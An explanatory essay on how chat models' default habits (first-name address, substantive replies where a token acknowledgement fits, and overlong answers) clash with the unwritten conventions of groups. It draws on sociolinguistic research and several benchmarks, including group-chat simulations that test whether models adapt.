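# When chat models' default style overrides local norms: forms of address, phatic replies and answer length

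## Three conversational conventions and what counts as a default

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation. Chat models tend to call people by their first names, to give substantive answers where a token reply would do, and to write more than the occasion needs. Groups of people also have conversational habits, which they seldom write down and which newcomers usually learn by watching. When a group adds a chat model to its conversations, the model's habits may conflict with the group's.

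In an invented example, a housing association's committee has a group chat whose member list shows everyone's full name. Mr Kowalski thanks Mrs Adeyemi for the minutes. Mrs Adeyemi asks Dr Lindgren whether the boiler quotation has arrived, and Dr Lindgren answers, "It has, Mrs Adeyemi. It's £4,200." After a dozen messages using titles and surnames, Mrs Adeyemi asks the committee's AI assistant when the inspector is coming. The assistant replies, "Thursday at ten, Margaret!"

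The answer is correct and friendly, and nobody had told the assistant to use surnames, but everyone else in the chat was using them. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a benchmark built on simulated group chats, attributes some failures of this sort to a default style that overrides the group's own convention. This explanation is hard to confirm, because a model that failed to detect the surnames would have written the same reply.

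### Names, titles and pronouns

Many European languages make speakers choose between a familiar and a polite word for "you". In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman called these T and V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*, and traced how the choice came to depend on power and solidarity. The power rule took hold between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, depending on the language. Under it, a superior said T and received V, as a parent did with a child, a master with a servant, or a noble with a commoner. Equals used the same form with each other, V among the upper classes and T among the lower. Solidarity is the like-mindedness that comes from sharing a family, a profession or a political cause. Because it is mutual, both speakers use the same form, T if they are close and V if they are not.

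The power and solidarity rules conflict for a parent, who is both close and superior, and for a waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant, who in the older scheme was neither. By the middle of the twentieth century, speakers mostly followed the solidarity rule in such cases. Brown and Gilman asked foreign students in Boston about six such relationships, and only 11 per cent of the French answers, 12 per cent of the German and 27 per cent of the Italian followed the one-sided power pattern. The sample was small and narrow (50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all from well-off professional families), but Brown and Gilman found the same trend in their interviews and their reading of contemporary literature.

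Power still affects who should suggest moving to the mutual familiar form (mutual T), which matters for the housing committee. The suggestion comes more gracefully from the elder, the richer or the employer. A junior who starts using the familiar form therefore makes two mistakes, using the wrong form and proposing a change that was someone else's to propose. Brown and Gilman also report, from several French informants, that mountaineers switch to mutual T above a certain altitude, so the convention can change with the situation even when the people are the same.

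English has lost the pronoun contrast and uses names to mark similar distinctions. Brown and Ford, in *Address in American English* (1961), collected forms of address from 38 American plays, a Boston drafting firm, 34 business executives and records of children's days in the Midwest. They found three patterns: both people use first names, both use title and surname, or one uses a first name and receives a title. The one-sided pattern followed age and occupational rank, and when the two conflicted, rank nearly always determined who received the title. Mutual title and surname was most common between adults who had just met, though five minutes of conversation might be enough to move them to first names. In Brown and Ford's account, the form depends on the relationship between the two people and cannot be predicted from the speaker or the listener alone.

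American usage has since changed. Murray (2002), in *A New Look at Address in American English*, repeated the study with more than 9,000 encounters. In the television data, adults went straight to mutual first names in 35 per cent of 426 first meetings. Across all sources, adults addressed someone at least fifteen years older by first name 58 per cent of the time, and people addressed a direct superior that way 28 per cent of the time. Restaurant servers, shop staff and telemarketers told Murray that they used customers' first names because company policy or a supervisor required it, in one worker's words "to let the customer know we care".

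A chat model that tends to use first names is following a decades-long trend in American English, and in many chats nobody would remark on it. It is a mistake only in a group that visibly does something else. The assistant's standing in the committee doesn't justify using a first name either. Whether it counts as a new acquaintance or a subordinate, the older American rules would have had it say "Mrs Adeyemi", and under Brown and Gilman's residual rule, only she could initiate the change to "Margaret".

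### Phatic talk and how much to say

Suppose Mr Kowalski posts the minutes and the other members each respond with a thumbs-up. If the assistant responds with a paragraph on how clearly the minutes set out the boiler problem, it breaks a different kind of convention, one about whether a reply needs any content.

In a 1923 essay, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski named this kind of talk "phatic communion". He describes it as speech in which "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words" (reprinted in *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays*, 1948). His examples are remarks about the weather and questions about where someone has come from. They break a silence that people would otherwise find uncomfortable or even threatening, and their informational content hardly matters.

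Phatic talk can be long. Malinowski describes a greeting followed by a flow of gossip, opinions, irrelevant happenings and personal history, which the listener endures while waiting for a turn. He also quotes with approval the remark that common courtesy requires people to say something even when there is hardly anything to say. A minimal answer can therefore be rude in small talk. A colleague who replies to "Nice weekend?" with only "Yes" has answered the question but comes across as a little cold.

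Zuckerman, in *The Phatic Communication and Communion*, argues that later scholars have confused two subjects under the word "phatic": making social bonds, and making and keeping contact over a channel. The thumbs-up under Mr Kowalski's minutes mainly serves contact, since it shows him that the message arrived and that people are still there. For chat models, "phatic reply" means a reply of this kind, which maintains contact and adds almost no information. A substantive reply engages with what the other person said. This narrow sense of "phatic" excludes Malinowski's long gossip, so a test result about emoji reactions may not apply to small talk.

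How much to say when a reply needs content is a separate question, and discussions of it usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Two of them concern quantity. A contribution should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative than that. Grice gives the example of someone repairing a car who needs four screws at a particular stage and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

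Grice was less sure of the second maxim than people who cite him tend to be. He allowed that saying too much might merely waste time without being a failure of cooperation. But surplus detail can also raise side issues, and it can mislead a listener who assumes there must be some point to it. He also suspected that the maxim was redundant, because a rule of relevance would have the same effect. Elsewhere he remarks that being unduly long-winded draws milder criticism than saying something one believes to be false. This seems true of the assistant too, since giving the committee three paragraphs on boiler inspections is a minor fault compared with inventing the date.

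Grice's maxim of quantity sets no fixed amount of information, because the right amount depends on the current purposes of the exchange. In his example of mending a car, four screws is the right number to hand over because the repair needs four at that stage. Similarly, a one-line answer can be right in one chat and curt in another because the people there are doing different things. Grice treated "Be polite" as a social rule that speakers also follow, separate from the conversational maxims. He conceded that his account was too narrow because it took the purpose of talk to be the efficient exchange of information. A polite answer can therefore need more words than the information alone requires.

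Length and substance vary independently. "Thursday at ten" is short but substantive, while five minutes of talk about the weather is long but phatic. If the convention is to acknowledge a message with only a thumbs-up, a model that replies "Thanks, the figure on page two looks high" breaks it by adding substance. The reply is already short, and shortening it further would not fix the problem.

### Adjusting to other speakers

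People adjust their use of conventions like these as they talk. Communication accommodation theory, which social psychologists have developed since the early 1970s, describes this adjustment, and Giles and Ogay (2007) set out its main terms in *Communication Accommodation Theory*. Speakers converge when they make their accent, speed, length of utterance or formality more like the other person's, and diverge when they accentuate the difference. In maintenance, a speaker keeps his or her original style whatever the other person does.

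Convergence tends to win approval and make communication easier, but speakers give up some of their own identity. Divergence can mark membership of a different group. This applies to writing as well as speech. Giles and Ogay cite an experiment in which women and men writing e-mail converged on their correspondents' style. Listeners generally rate speakers who converge above those who diverge or keep their own style, though they can find too much convergence patronising. They also expect the person of lower status to converge more.

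The assistant that writes "Margaret" after a dozen surnames looks like a case of maintenance. According to Giles and Ogay, maintenance in people can come from insensitivity to the other person's style, or it can be a quiet, deliberate way of asserting one's own identity or autonomy. An observer who has only the words cannot tell which. The theory separates what the speaker measurably does, what the speaker intends and what the listener perceives, and these can differ. In Spain at one time, a Castilian speaker who tried out some Catalan would often get a reply in Castilian. Measured as behaviour, that was convergence, yet the Catalans meant it to keep the other person at a distance, and the Castilians took it that way. A chat model's transcripts show its behaviour, but any claim about intention needs another kind of evidence.

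People disagree about whether a machine should accommodate. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) varied names, family roles, countries, dialect and informal spelling in messages and asked people to judge possible automatic replies. Some wanted replies that adapted, and gave social norms and accommodation among their reasons. Others wanted the same behaviour for everyone, because they thought adaptation was unnecessary or too hard for a system to do well, or feared false assumptions about the sender. The worry about false assumptions is stronger when a system guesses from a name or a dialect what sort of person is writing than when the members of a chat have repeatedly shown it how they address one another. Still, a model that does not imitate its users is not necessarily doing something wrong.

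### Where a default might come from

A default is what a model does when nothing in the context, meaning the text available to it when it replies, calls for one style rather than another. Truly neutral contexts are hard to find, since a report of a software fault already suggests brevity and a condolence message already suggests warmth, so a model may well have different defaults in different settings. The definition describes a regular pattern of behaviour, whatever its cause, and measuring that pattern requires chats that show no local convention.

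Developers train chat models in stages, and a default could arise in more than one of them. They first train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. They often train a separate reward model on such judgements and use its scores to steer post-training. If the people making the judgements liked warm, full answers, the reward model would score them higher, and the finished assistant might produce them even where nobody wanted them. A habit such as using first names might instead come from the base model's training text, given how common first names have become.

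An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Researchers use it in testing to label what the tested model has done, and labels used this way don't change that model. If a model is said to have "breached" a norm in a benchmark, this usually means that an LLM judge labelled its reply as a breach.

### What counts as an override

A local norm is a convention that a particular group or conversation follows, and that its members show by their behaviour without stating it as a rule. An override is a breach of a local norm that meets three conditions:

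- evidence of the norm was visible to the model before it replied;
- an occasion to comply arose;
- the breach went in the direction of the model's default.

A single message is weak evidence for faulting a model for ignoring a chat's convention. If the assistant had seen only Mr Kowalski writing to "Dr Lindgren", it could not have known whether everyone used titles or whether people used them only for those of higher rank, which is Brown and Ford's one-sided pattern. The committee's chat resolves this ambiguity because several members use titles for one another.

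The requirement of an occasion excludes replies to which the norm doesn't apply. For example, "Thursday at ten" includes no name, so it neither follows nor breaks the committee's convention. If a model replied this way throughout a conversation, a count of breaches would make it look well adapted when it had only avoided addressing anyone.

A breach of a local norm is an override only if it goes in the direction of the model's default. If a model that normally uses first names joins a group of friends who do the same and addresses one of them as "Mrs Adeyemi", it has broken their norm, but its default cannot explain the breach. The same is true of a model that usually writes substantive replies but stays silent where the others leave a thumbs-up.

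Three other failures are easily confused with overrides. In the simplest, the model does not know the norm because nothing in its context revealed it. For example, the committee's habit of using surnames may have been visible only in last year's messages, when the assistant received only today's. Cases where the evidence was visible are harder to interpret. A model that saw every surname but failed to infer the norm could give the same reply as one that inferred it and wrote "Margaret" anyway. Both count as overrides under the three conditions, which concern behaviour. However, the word "override" suggests that the model understood the norm and followed its habit instead, and that stronger claim needs separate evidence.

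A reasonable guess made before any evidence is not an override either. Giles and Ogay recount that one of them wore his usual casual clothes to a meeting with the heads of physical sciences, who were in dark suits. The next week he wore a suit and tie to meet the heads of social sciences, who were in sweaters and jeans. He had nothing to warn him the first time, so he followed his habit, but the second time he applied what he had learned from the wrong group. A model that opens a new chat with a first name is in the same position as he was in the first week, and given Murray's figures its guess is defensible.

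Finally, an override differs from disobeying a stated instruction. If Mrs Adeyemi had written "Please use titles here" and the assistant had still called her Margaret, it would have had nothing to infer and would simply have failed to follow an instruction. Conversely, the association's software supplier might have told the assistant to use first names with everyone, much as the employers of Murray's telemarketers did, or its developer's published specification might favour first names. The assistant would then have been obeying a rule, perhaps a bad one, when it called her Margaret, and someone reading only the chat could not tell.

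## What models do when no convention is signalled

If the committee's assistant receives a question with no earlier messages or instructions, its style can come only from the model or the question. Testing a model this way shows which style it leans toward, but not whether it would keep that style after a dozen messages in the opposite one. Most researchers have also added something to the bare question, such as a request to chat casually or a sample of prose to continue, and each addition makes it harder to treat the result as the model's default.

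### Answer length

YapBench, which the company tabularis.ai published in January 2026, comes closest to testing models with no convention signalled. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent 304 English prompts to 76 chat models, each in a new conversation with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a business usually places before a chat). Of the prompts, 126 ask for a single fact and 118 for a command or one line of code. The other 60 are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help", "ok" or a row of dots.

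For every prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A reply's YapScore is the number of characters by which it exceeds the baseline, with a floor of zero:

YapScore = max(0, response length − baseline length)

For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. The answer "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and scores 12. If the model adds the year of publication, a note on the pen name and an offer to summarise the plot, the score can easily pass 200. The answer "Orwell" is seven characters under the baseline and scores zero instead of a negative number.

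To compare models, Borisov and colleagues take the median score in each of the three categories and average the three medians into a YapIndex. The lowest of the 76 was 22.7, for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and the highest was 1,427, for glm-4.5. These are some of the results from Borisov and colleagues, in characters beyond the baseline:

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear or empty messages | Single facts | One line of code |
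|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| gpt-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| gpt-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| gpt-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| glm-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Nearly all of the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2 comes from the unclear messages. On single facts, the two differ by only 13.5 characters, or two or three words. gpt-5 had the lowest median on facts but wrote 272.5 extra characters when the message was unclear, while gpt-4o kept its replies to unclear messages fairly short but surrounded single lines of code with explanation. A model can have one default for trivia and a quite different one for code, so calling it "verbose" is not much use without saying which kind of message prompts the long replies.

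Newer models are slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between release date and YapIndex was 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Settings can matter more than age. Switching on extended reasoning barely changed the YapIndex of claude-opus-4.5, halved that of deepseek-v3.2 and tripled that of qwen-plus, even though the index covers only the final answer. The newest models tested date from the end of 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

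I would trust the spread more than the ranking. The gap between 23 and 1,427 is real, but the gap between 87 and 97 is within the margins of error that Borisov and colleagues report.

The score also has other limitations. Borisov and colleagues did not check correctness, so a model that wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia would get a perfect score of zero. The score also treats politeness as excess. Because every prompt calls for brevity, a model could score well by being curt everywhere, including where people want detail. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail as a control. They attribute the extra text to post-training, citing evidence that reward models favour longer answers, but their own test measures only the finished models.

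### Replies to "ok", "got it" and "never mind"

Some of YapBench's unclear prompts are phatic, such as "ok", "cool" and "thanks", with baselines such as "OK." and "You're welcome." But YapBench reports only one median for the whole category, which also contains keyboard mashing, strings of emoji and bare numbers, so it doesn't show how models handle phatic prompts in particular. Given "42", Gemini 3 Flash produced a long list that included Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. This is a good example of a model elaborating on an unclear prompt, but "42" is not a pleasantry. Even "ok" is an odd test, because as the first message of a conversation it acknowledges nothing, and asking what the user wants is a sensible response.

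*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a user gets an answer and then either closes the subject ("Got it") or cancels it ("Never mind"), and the model writes the next line. After an explanation of Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, for example, "Glad to help clarify!" is a good reply to "Got it", while explaining the idea again in other words is a bad one. An LLM judge classified each reply as an answer, an acknowledgement, an apology and so on, and fixed rules determined which classes passed. On a sample of 60 replies from the whole benchmark, the judge and a human annotator agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether a reply passed.

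The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and six small open ones. In everyday conversations, the two Llama models replied acceptably to 55 and 60 per cent of closing signals such as "Got it", and the other five to between 85 and 100 per cent. The Llama models replied acceptably to "Never mind" 45 and 65 per cent of the time, and the others at least 95 per cent. Moore and colleagues also ran versions in which the model had a reference document or played a business role. Across all versions, models replied acceptably to 75 per cent of closing signals, and 81 per cent of the failures were further answers, so about one closing signal in five drew more content.

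The instructions asked for ordinary conversation in turns of about one sentence, so these replies failed mostly because of what they said rather than their length. But the generous pass criteria allow not only "You're welcome" and silence but also a change of topic or "Is there anything else you'd like to know?", which would look out of place in a committee whose members acknowledge minutes with a thumbs-up. So the share of truly phatic replies may be well below the pass rate.

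Moore and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness suppresses minimal acknowledgements in the Llama models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other five models were also trained as assistants and mostly acknowledged a "Got it" without adding to the answer.

Telephone calls offer a richer comparison because people on the phone constantly use backchannels, short signals such as "uh-huh" that show they are listening. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) took 200 calls between strangers from Switchboard, a collection of recorded and transcribed conversations, and had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two smaller models generate calls on the same topics. In the main part of a call, people averaged 14 words per turn, GPT-4 between 53 and 56, and Claude between 78 and 84.

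The real callers said "uh-huh" about once per hundred words. GPT-4 and Claude almost never said it until the prompt told them to, and then only 0.12 and 0.14 times per hundred words. Counting per word exaggerates the gap because the models' turns were so long. By a rough calculation from the averages, people said "uh-huh" once every seven turns, the instructed Claude once every nine and the instructed GPT-4 once every fifteen. Even with the instruction, the models often followed "uh-huh" with a full turn, whereas people let it stand alone.

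Real callers wound down with an "okay" in 83 per cent of closings, but the models almost never did. People's closing turns averaged five or six words, compared with 29 to 56 for GPT-4 and Claude. In some of the invented calls, a polite remark about talking again led the speakers to make an actual appointment.

However, Mayor and colleagues' models were playing strangers on the telephone, so the calls show how well a model can play that role rather than how it writes by default as an assistant. The prompt also told them to aim for 50 turns and not to end the call early. The two smaller models wrote turns much closer to human length, at 17 and 19 words, but some of the difference may be because they wrote each call in one go, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request.

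In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025) used the same collection of calls. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 30 lines of a real conversation, asked for the next line, and had a classifier label its dialogue act, or function in the conversation. Opinions made up 36 per cent of Llama's lines and 35 per cent of Mistral's, compared with 24 per cent of people's. The models also asked more yes-or-no questions. Maitra and colleagues write that the models produce too few backchannels, but in their table backchannels made up 13.6 per cent of Llama's lines and 11.8 per cent of both Mistral's and people's. The table may also be based on very few lines, since all four of Mistral's percentages are multiples of one seventeenth.

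The models also tended to write lines that ended the call when the speakers in a transcript averaged fewer than six words per turn. A model with that habit would do badly at phatic talk among friends who enjoy trading one-word replies.

In small talk, the older models were far too informative. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers hold 150 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, each instructed to be a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. Raters who did not know who had written each reply scored its wordiness from 1 to 5. The models averaged 4.55, compared with 1.23 for the volunteers. The models' replies were also much more specific. After one model explained the advantages of switching phones, a volunteer complained of feeling "reprimanded for conveying an opinion".

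The models grew wordier during these conversations, although their partners were sending short messages. In Giles and Ogay's terms, the models failed to converge. But Ramnauth and colleagues had no talkative volunteers for comparison, so the short messages may have had some effect that was hidden by the overall increase in length. The gap was much wider than anything in NC-Bench. Moore and colleagues tested mostly newer models, but they also asked for one-sentence turns, and either could account for the better results.

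### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

Evidence about forms of address is scarcer and less direct. Hindi and Bengali mark respect even when the speaker is talking about someone who isn't there. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" has to be either the honorific *ve chikitsak hain* or the non-honorific *vaha chikitsak hai*.

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied how six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Krutrim-2, use honorific pronouns and verb forms in Hindi and Bengali. They gave each model a description of a person (age group, gender, fame and so on) and asked for a short paragraph in one of the two languages. In another version, the model wrote the paragraph in English and then translated it. Translation is a useful test because English pronouns and verbs don't mark respect, so the model must add a distinction that is missing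 from the English text. For comparison, they examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language.

In the main analysis, honorific forms appeared in 86.6 per cent of the Bengali Wikipedia articles and 77.9 per cent of the Hindi ones. A later passage swaps the two percentages, which affects how far some models depart from Wikipedia. Under either reading, GPT-4o used honorifics less often than Hindi Wikipedia when it translated paragraphs about named people into Hindi, at 56.1 per cent. When the models wrote directly in Bengali, most of them often exceeded the Wikipedia rate, so they used honorifics in more than three quarters of cases whichever figure is correct.

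If a model tends to use first names in English, we still can't predict that it will use familiar forms in Bengali. The task also matters. When the prompt gave no name, GPT-4o distinguished less sharply in its original paragraphs between famous and infamous people, or between old and young. There may be no single correct rate for a model to match, because the native speakers Mukherjee and colleagues consulted disagreed about which form they would use for the same person. GPT-4o also did the labelling, and its labels agreed with human labels less often in Bengali (85 per cent) than in Hindi (93 per cent).

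All of this concerns how a model refers to third parties. Mukherjee and colleagues do not study what it calls the person it is talking to, which they leave to future work. SCENE does not isolate the default for first names in English either, because Jacniacki and Bilski's result on address comes from group chats that already had their own conventions. A simple, direct test would show the assistant a member list with titles and full names, include no message in which anyone addresses anyone else, and count how often the assistant wrote "Margaret", "Mrs Adeyemi" or no name.

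### Friendly greetings and dense grammar

Register includes grammar as well as names. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the grammar of people and models across genres ranging from academic articles to podcasts and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, gave a model the first passage, and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's text with the author's own second passage by counting 66 linguistic features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to distinguish kinds of writing.

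GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns such as "development" that are made from verbs or adjectives) at 2.1 times the human rate, and present participial clauses at 5.3 times. One of its sentences about a wrestling match has two such clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Features like these pack more information into each sentence. GPT-4o's style is better described as dense than formal, because it used passives that name no agent, which are common in academic prose, only about half as often as people did.

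Reinhart and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer questions and carry out requests. Only the base models stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports a related pattern in news writing, where newer instruction-tuned models had less varied grammar and vocabulary than people or older base models. Those models differed in both generation and tuning, so the Llama 3 comparison is better evidence that tuning is responsible.

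Other work finds the same density where people write more personally. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that model text was denser than both students' and experts' reports, and that the students' older reports were notable for contractions, first-person pronouns and words like "well". In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), pronouns fell by 40 to 60 per cent when three models revised people's essays, and even minimal edits removed 31 to 56 per cent of them. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

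Reinhart and colleagues gave their models 500 words of the target style and told them to match it, so the output does not show pure defaults. The models still failed to match the style, but without a run that omitted the sample, nobody can say how far it moved them. A model might have gone most of the way from its usual prose towards the style of a podcast and still have used too many nouns. The result shows incomplete adaptation to one text, which is a weaker finding than a default overriding a convention that several people share.

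A model can be casual in address and dense in grammar because the two involve different choices. A form of address is usually one word, whereas grammatical density depends on choices in every sentence, such as whether to use a noun or a verb, or one long clause or two short ones. The committee's assistant could write, "Hi Margaret! Confirmation of the inspector's arrival came through this morning, ensuring completion of the assessment on Thursday." The greeting would suit a note to a friend, but the rest reads like a report. A model can just as easily combine a formal address with conversational grammar: "He's coming Thursday at ten, Mrs Adeyemi, and I'll shout if that changes."

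People mix the two as well. A hospital letter, for example, may begin with the patient's first name and continue in administrative prose. None of these researchers scored address and grammar in the same replies, so the combination in chat models is an inference from separate findings. This combination means that a single "formality" rating could hide a breach of convention. The message to Margaret might be rated moderately formal overall, which is about right for a committee, even though its first two words break the committee's convention.

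## Group-chat simulations with opposing norms

Jacniacki and Bilski built SCENE to test models in simulated group chats. The other members of each chat follow an unstated norm, and an LLM judge records whether the model does too. Each norm has an opposite, so a model can't do well by always behaving the same way. For example, members use first names in some chats and titles in others.

Jacniacki and Bilski both work at Humalike, which sells software that helps AI agents fit into group chats, including a component that detects a group's norms and adjusts the agent's replies. In the company's launch post, a co-founder recalls that people in a group chat immediately recognised a community manager the company had built as a bot. Humalike therefore has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models fit in badly. But the researchers published their prompts and three sample episodes with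 their results, so readers can check some of the design.

### Writing a scenario

Five choices define each scenario. Together they form a tuple, or ordered list:

τ = (e, n, ℓ, s, p)

The event, e, is what is happening in the chat. The 13 events include exam results, a bug report, plans for a social event, a joke that pushes the limits and a quarrel between two members. The norm, n, is one of 14, which form seven opposing pairs.

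The elicitor, ℓ, gives the subject model (the model under test) an occasion to follow or breach the norm. In the most direct of the seven kinds, someone addresses the model by name and expects a response. In another, a member confidently makes a claim that the model's private information contradicts. The least direct is a noticeable silence, in which no other member responds to something that calls for a response.

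The sanction, s, is how the group shows disapproval after a breach. There are six kinds: members may react with a corrective emoji such as a skull, ignore the message, make an indirect remark, say openly what was wrong, change the subject, or parody the offender's wording.

The last choice, p, is whether the subject model sees a precedent before it first acts, meaning one case in which another member breaches the norm and the rest sanction that member.

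Multiplying the options gives 13 × 14 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 15,288 combinations. Jacniacki and Bilski then filter out combinations that make no sense, such as emoji sanctions in a chat without emoji reactions, and report that 21,952 remain. They attribute the excess to checking each norm, elicitor and sanction separately against the event, but this can't be right, because filtering can't add combinations. The pool of possible scenarios is therefore smaller than the paper states, though the mistake doesn't affect the results, since the experiment used only 200 tuples.

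Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, writes each scenario in two stages. In the first it receives only the event and the elicitor, and produces a scaffold that everyone in the chat can see:

- a description of the channel;
- three or four personas with names and one-line biographies;
- the first four to six messages;
- the message that serves as the elicitor.

It is instructed not to suggest any rule specific to the group. It isn't told which norm the scenario will test, so it can't reveal that norm in these opening messages.

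In the second stage, Gemini 3 Flash receives the whole tuple and writes hidden instructions for the personas. These describe how each persona behaves under the norm and how the group will respond if the subject model breaks it. If the tuple calls for a precedent, the instructions also script that exchange. No persona may state, paraphrase or quote the norm.

If SCENE simulated the housing committee, the first stage might produce a chat about the boiler with no names in it. The second would privately tell the personas to write "Mrs Adeyemi" and "Dr Lindgren" from then on. The assistant would see this convention only as the conversation continued. In scenarios without a precedent, it might have to reply before anyone had followed the convention, and using a first name then would be a reasonable guess rather than an override.

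### Running an episode

Gemini 3 Flash also plays the personas and decides who acts next. The personas and the subject model can each send a message, react to an earlier one with an emoji, or do nothing. This matters for phatic replies because the model, like Mr Kowalski, can acknowledge the minutes with a thumbs-up.

The subject model's instructions tell it that it is a participant in the chat and should respond as it naturally would. They don't mention norms, tests or scripted personas, but they do tell the model to keep its messages "short and consistent with the channel". The request for short messages applies in every episode, even when the group favours long answers, and the request for consistency is a mild hint to fit in.

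If the model breaches the norm, the personas apply the assigned sanction and the conversation continues, which gives the model a chance to recover. An episode lasts at most eight turns, each of which can contain several messages (the first turn of one published episode has six). It can end sooner if the model has been sanctioned and has had enough further chances to act, or if an automatic audit finds that the simulation has gone wrong.

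An LLM judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, then reads the transcript. Unlike the subject model, it is given the norm and the assigned sanction. It can label a message as a demonstration, a breach, a sanction or a repair, and it leaves uncertain cases unlabeled. A repair is a message in which the offender acknowledges, corrects or withdraws the breach. The judge separately records whether a model began to comply after a sanction without an explicit repair.

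Jacniacki and Bilski tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral Medium 3.1. Each model went through the 200 tuples five times, for 1,000 episodes per model and 6,000 in total.

### The seven pairs

These are the seven pairs, with short descriptions in place of the paper's labels:

| Norm | Opposing norm |
|---|---|
| Give a phatic reply | Give a substantive reply |
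| Respond with dark humour | Respond with emotional support |
| Leave the target of an attack to respond | Step in as a bystander |
| Answer concisely | Answer at length |
| Give advice only when someone asks for it | Offer practical help by default |
| Mark jokes as jokes | Keep jokes deadpan |
| Use informal address | Use formal address |

Pairing groups with opposing norms helps distinguish adaptation from habit. If a model always used first names, it would get a perfect score on a test that included only informal groups, even though it hadn't adapted to them. When half the groups use titles, the same model scores 1 in the informal chats and 0 in the formal ones, for an average of 0.5. In Jacniacki and Bilski's words, a model whose default matches one norm "loses by construction on the other". A model that adapts can score well on both.

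Some pairs do this more strictly than others. In a single greeting, the assistant has to choose between "Margaret" and "Mrs Adeyemi" unless it leaves out the name. But an assistant that never jokes can hardly break the rule about marking jokes, and might not visibly break the deadpan rule either.

### Three sample episodes

Jacniacki and Bilski print three episodes to illustrate the main outcomes. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 plays Julian, a member of a software team dealing with a fault. The team's norm is to answer a factual question in one word or one line when a short answer is known. The elicitor addresses Julian directly, and the sanction for a breach is to ignore it. The tuple also specifies a precedent, but the printed transcript doesn't show one.

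Kenji reports that 12 per cent of requests are producing server errors, and Julian suspects the rule that checks Irish addresses. Marisol asks whether a recent update changed the rule. Julian asks Priya, who replies, "Labels only, no regex changes on my end." (A regex is a pattern for checking text.) The judge labels her answer a demonstration of the norm.

Priya later asks whether the test system is passing its address tests. Julian replies that the test system "won't catch it", because the tests don't cover Irish postcodes with an optional space. The judge labels this a breach. Marisol then writes, "I'll run the mobile regression suite now to confirm." The judge labels her message a sanction, reasoning that she has turned away from Julian's long answer. Julian then gives the cause of the fault, an example of the two postcode formats and a reference number for the error. The judge labels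 this a repair.

Jacniacki and Bilski say the episode shows a strong model reading a sanction correctly and recovering, but the transcript supports this only weakly. Julian's breach is one 15-word sentence, while the repair is about 25 words long. Marisol's sanction looks like ordinary work on the fault, and her words "to confirm" suggest that she is following up on what Julian said. Opus 4.7 may have continued with the job without noticing any disapproval.

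It is also doubtful whether the reply breached the norm. A bare "Yes" would have satisfied it, but might have misled Priya into thinking the address rule was sound, when the tests could not have detected the fault. In Grice's terms, the extra information served the purpose of the exchange. One episode can't show how often the judge made questionable calls like these, but it does show that it is harder to judge whether an answer is concise than whether it uses a surname.

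The second episode is a clearer failure. Llama 3.3-70B plays Silas, who is planning a trip with friends under the same norm of concise answers. Jason says that the 18th to the 20th "works for me". When Elara asks whether the cabin's kitchen has a real oven, Silas says it has a full-size one, then mentions the large fridge and the space for preparing food. Silas writes 11 of the 14 printed messages. In the last few, he offers to contact the owner, suggests a list of board games and promises a shared document for game ideas. The judge counted two breaches, four sanctions and no repairs.

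Most of Silas's messages don't answer a factual question, so the concise-answer norm doesn't cover them. The count of two breaches therefore understates how badly he fits in. The number of messages would probably annoy a human friend more than the remark about the fridge.

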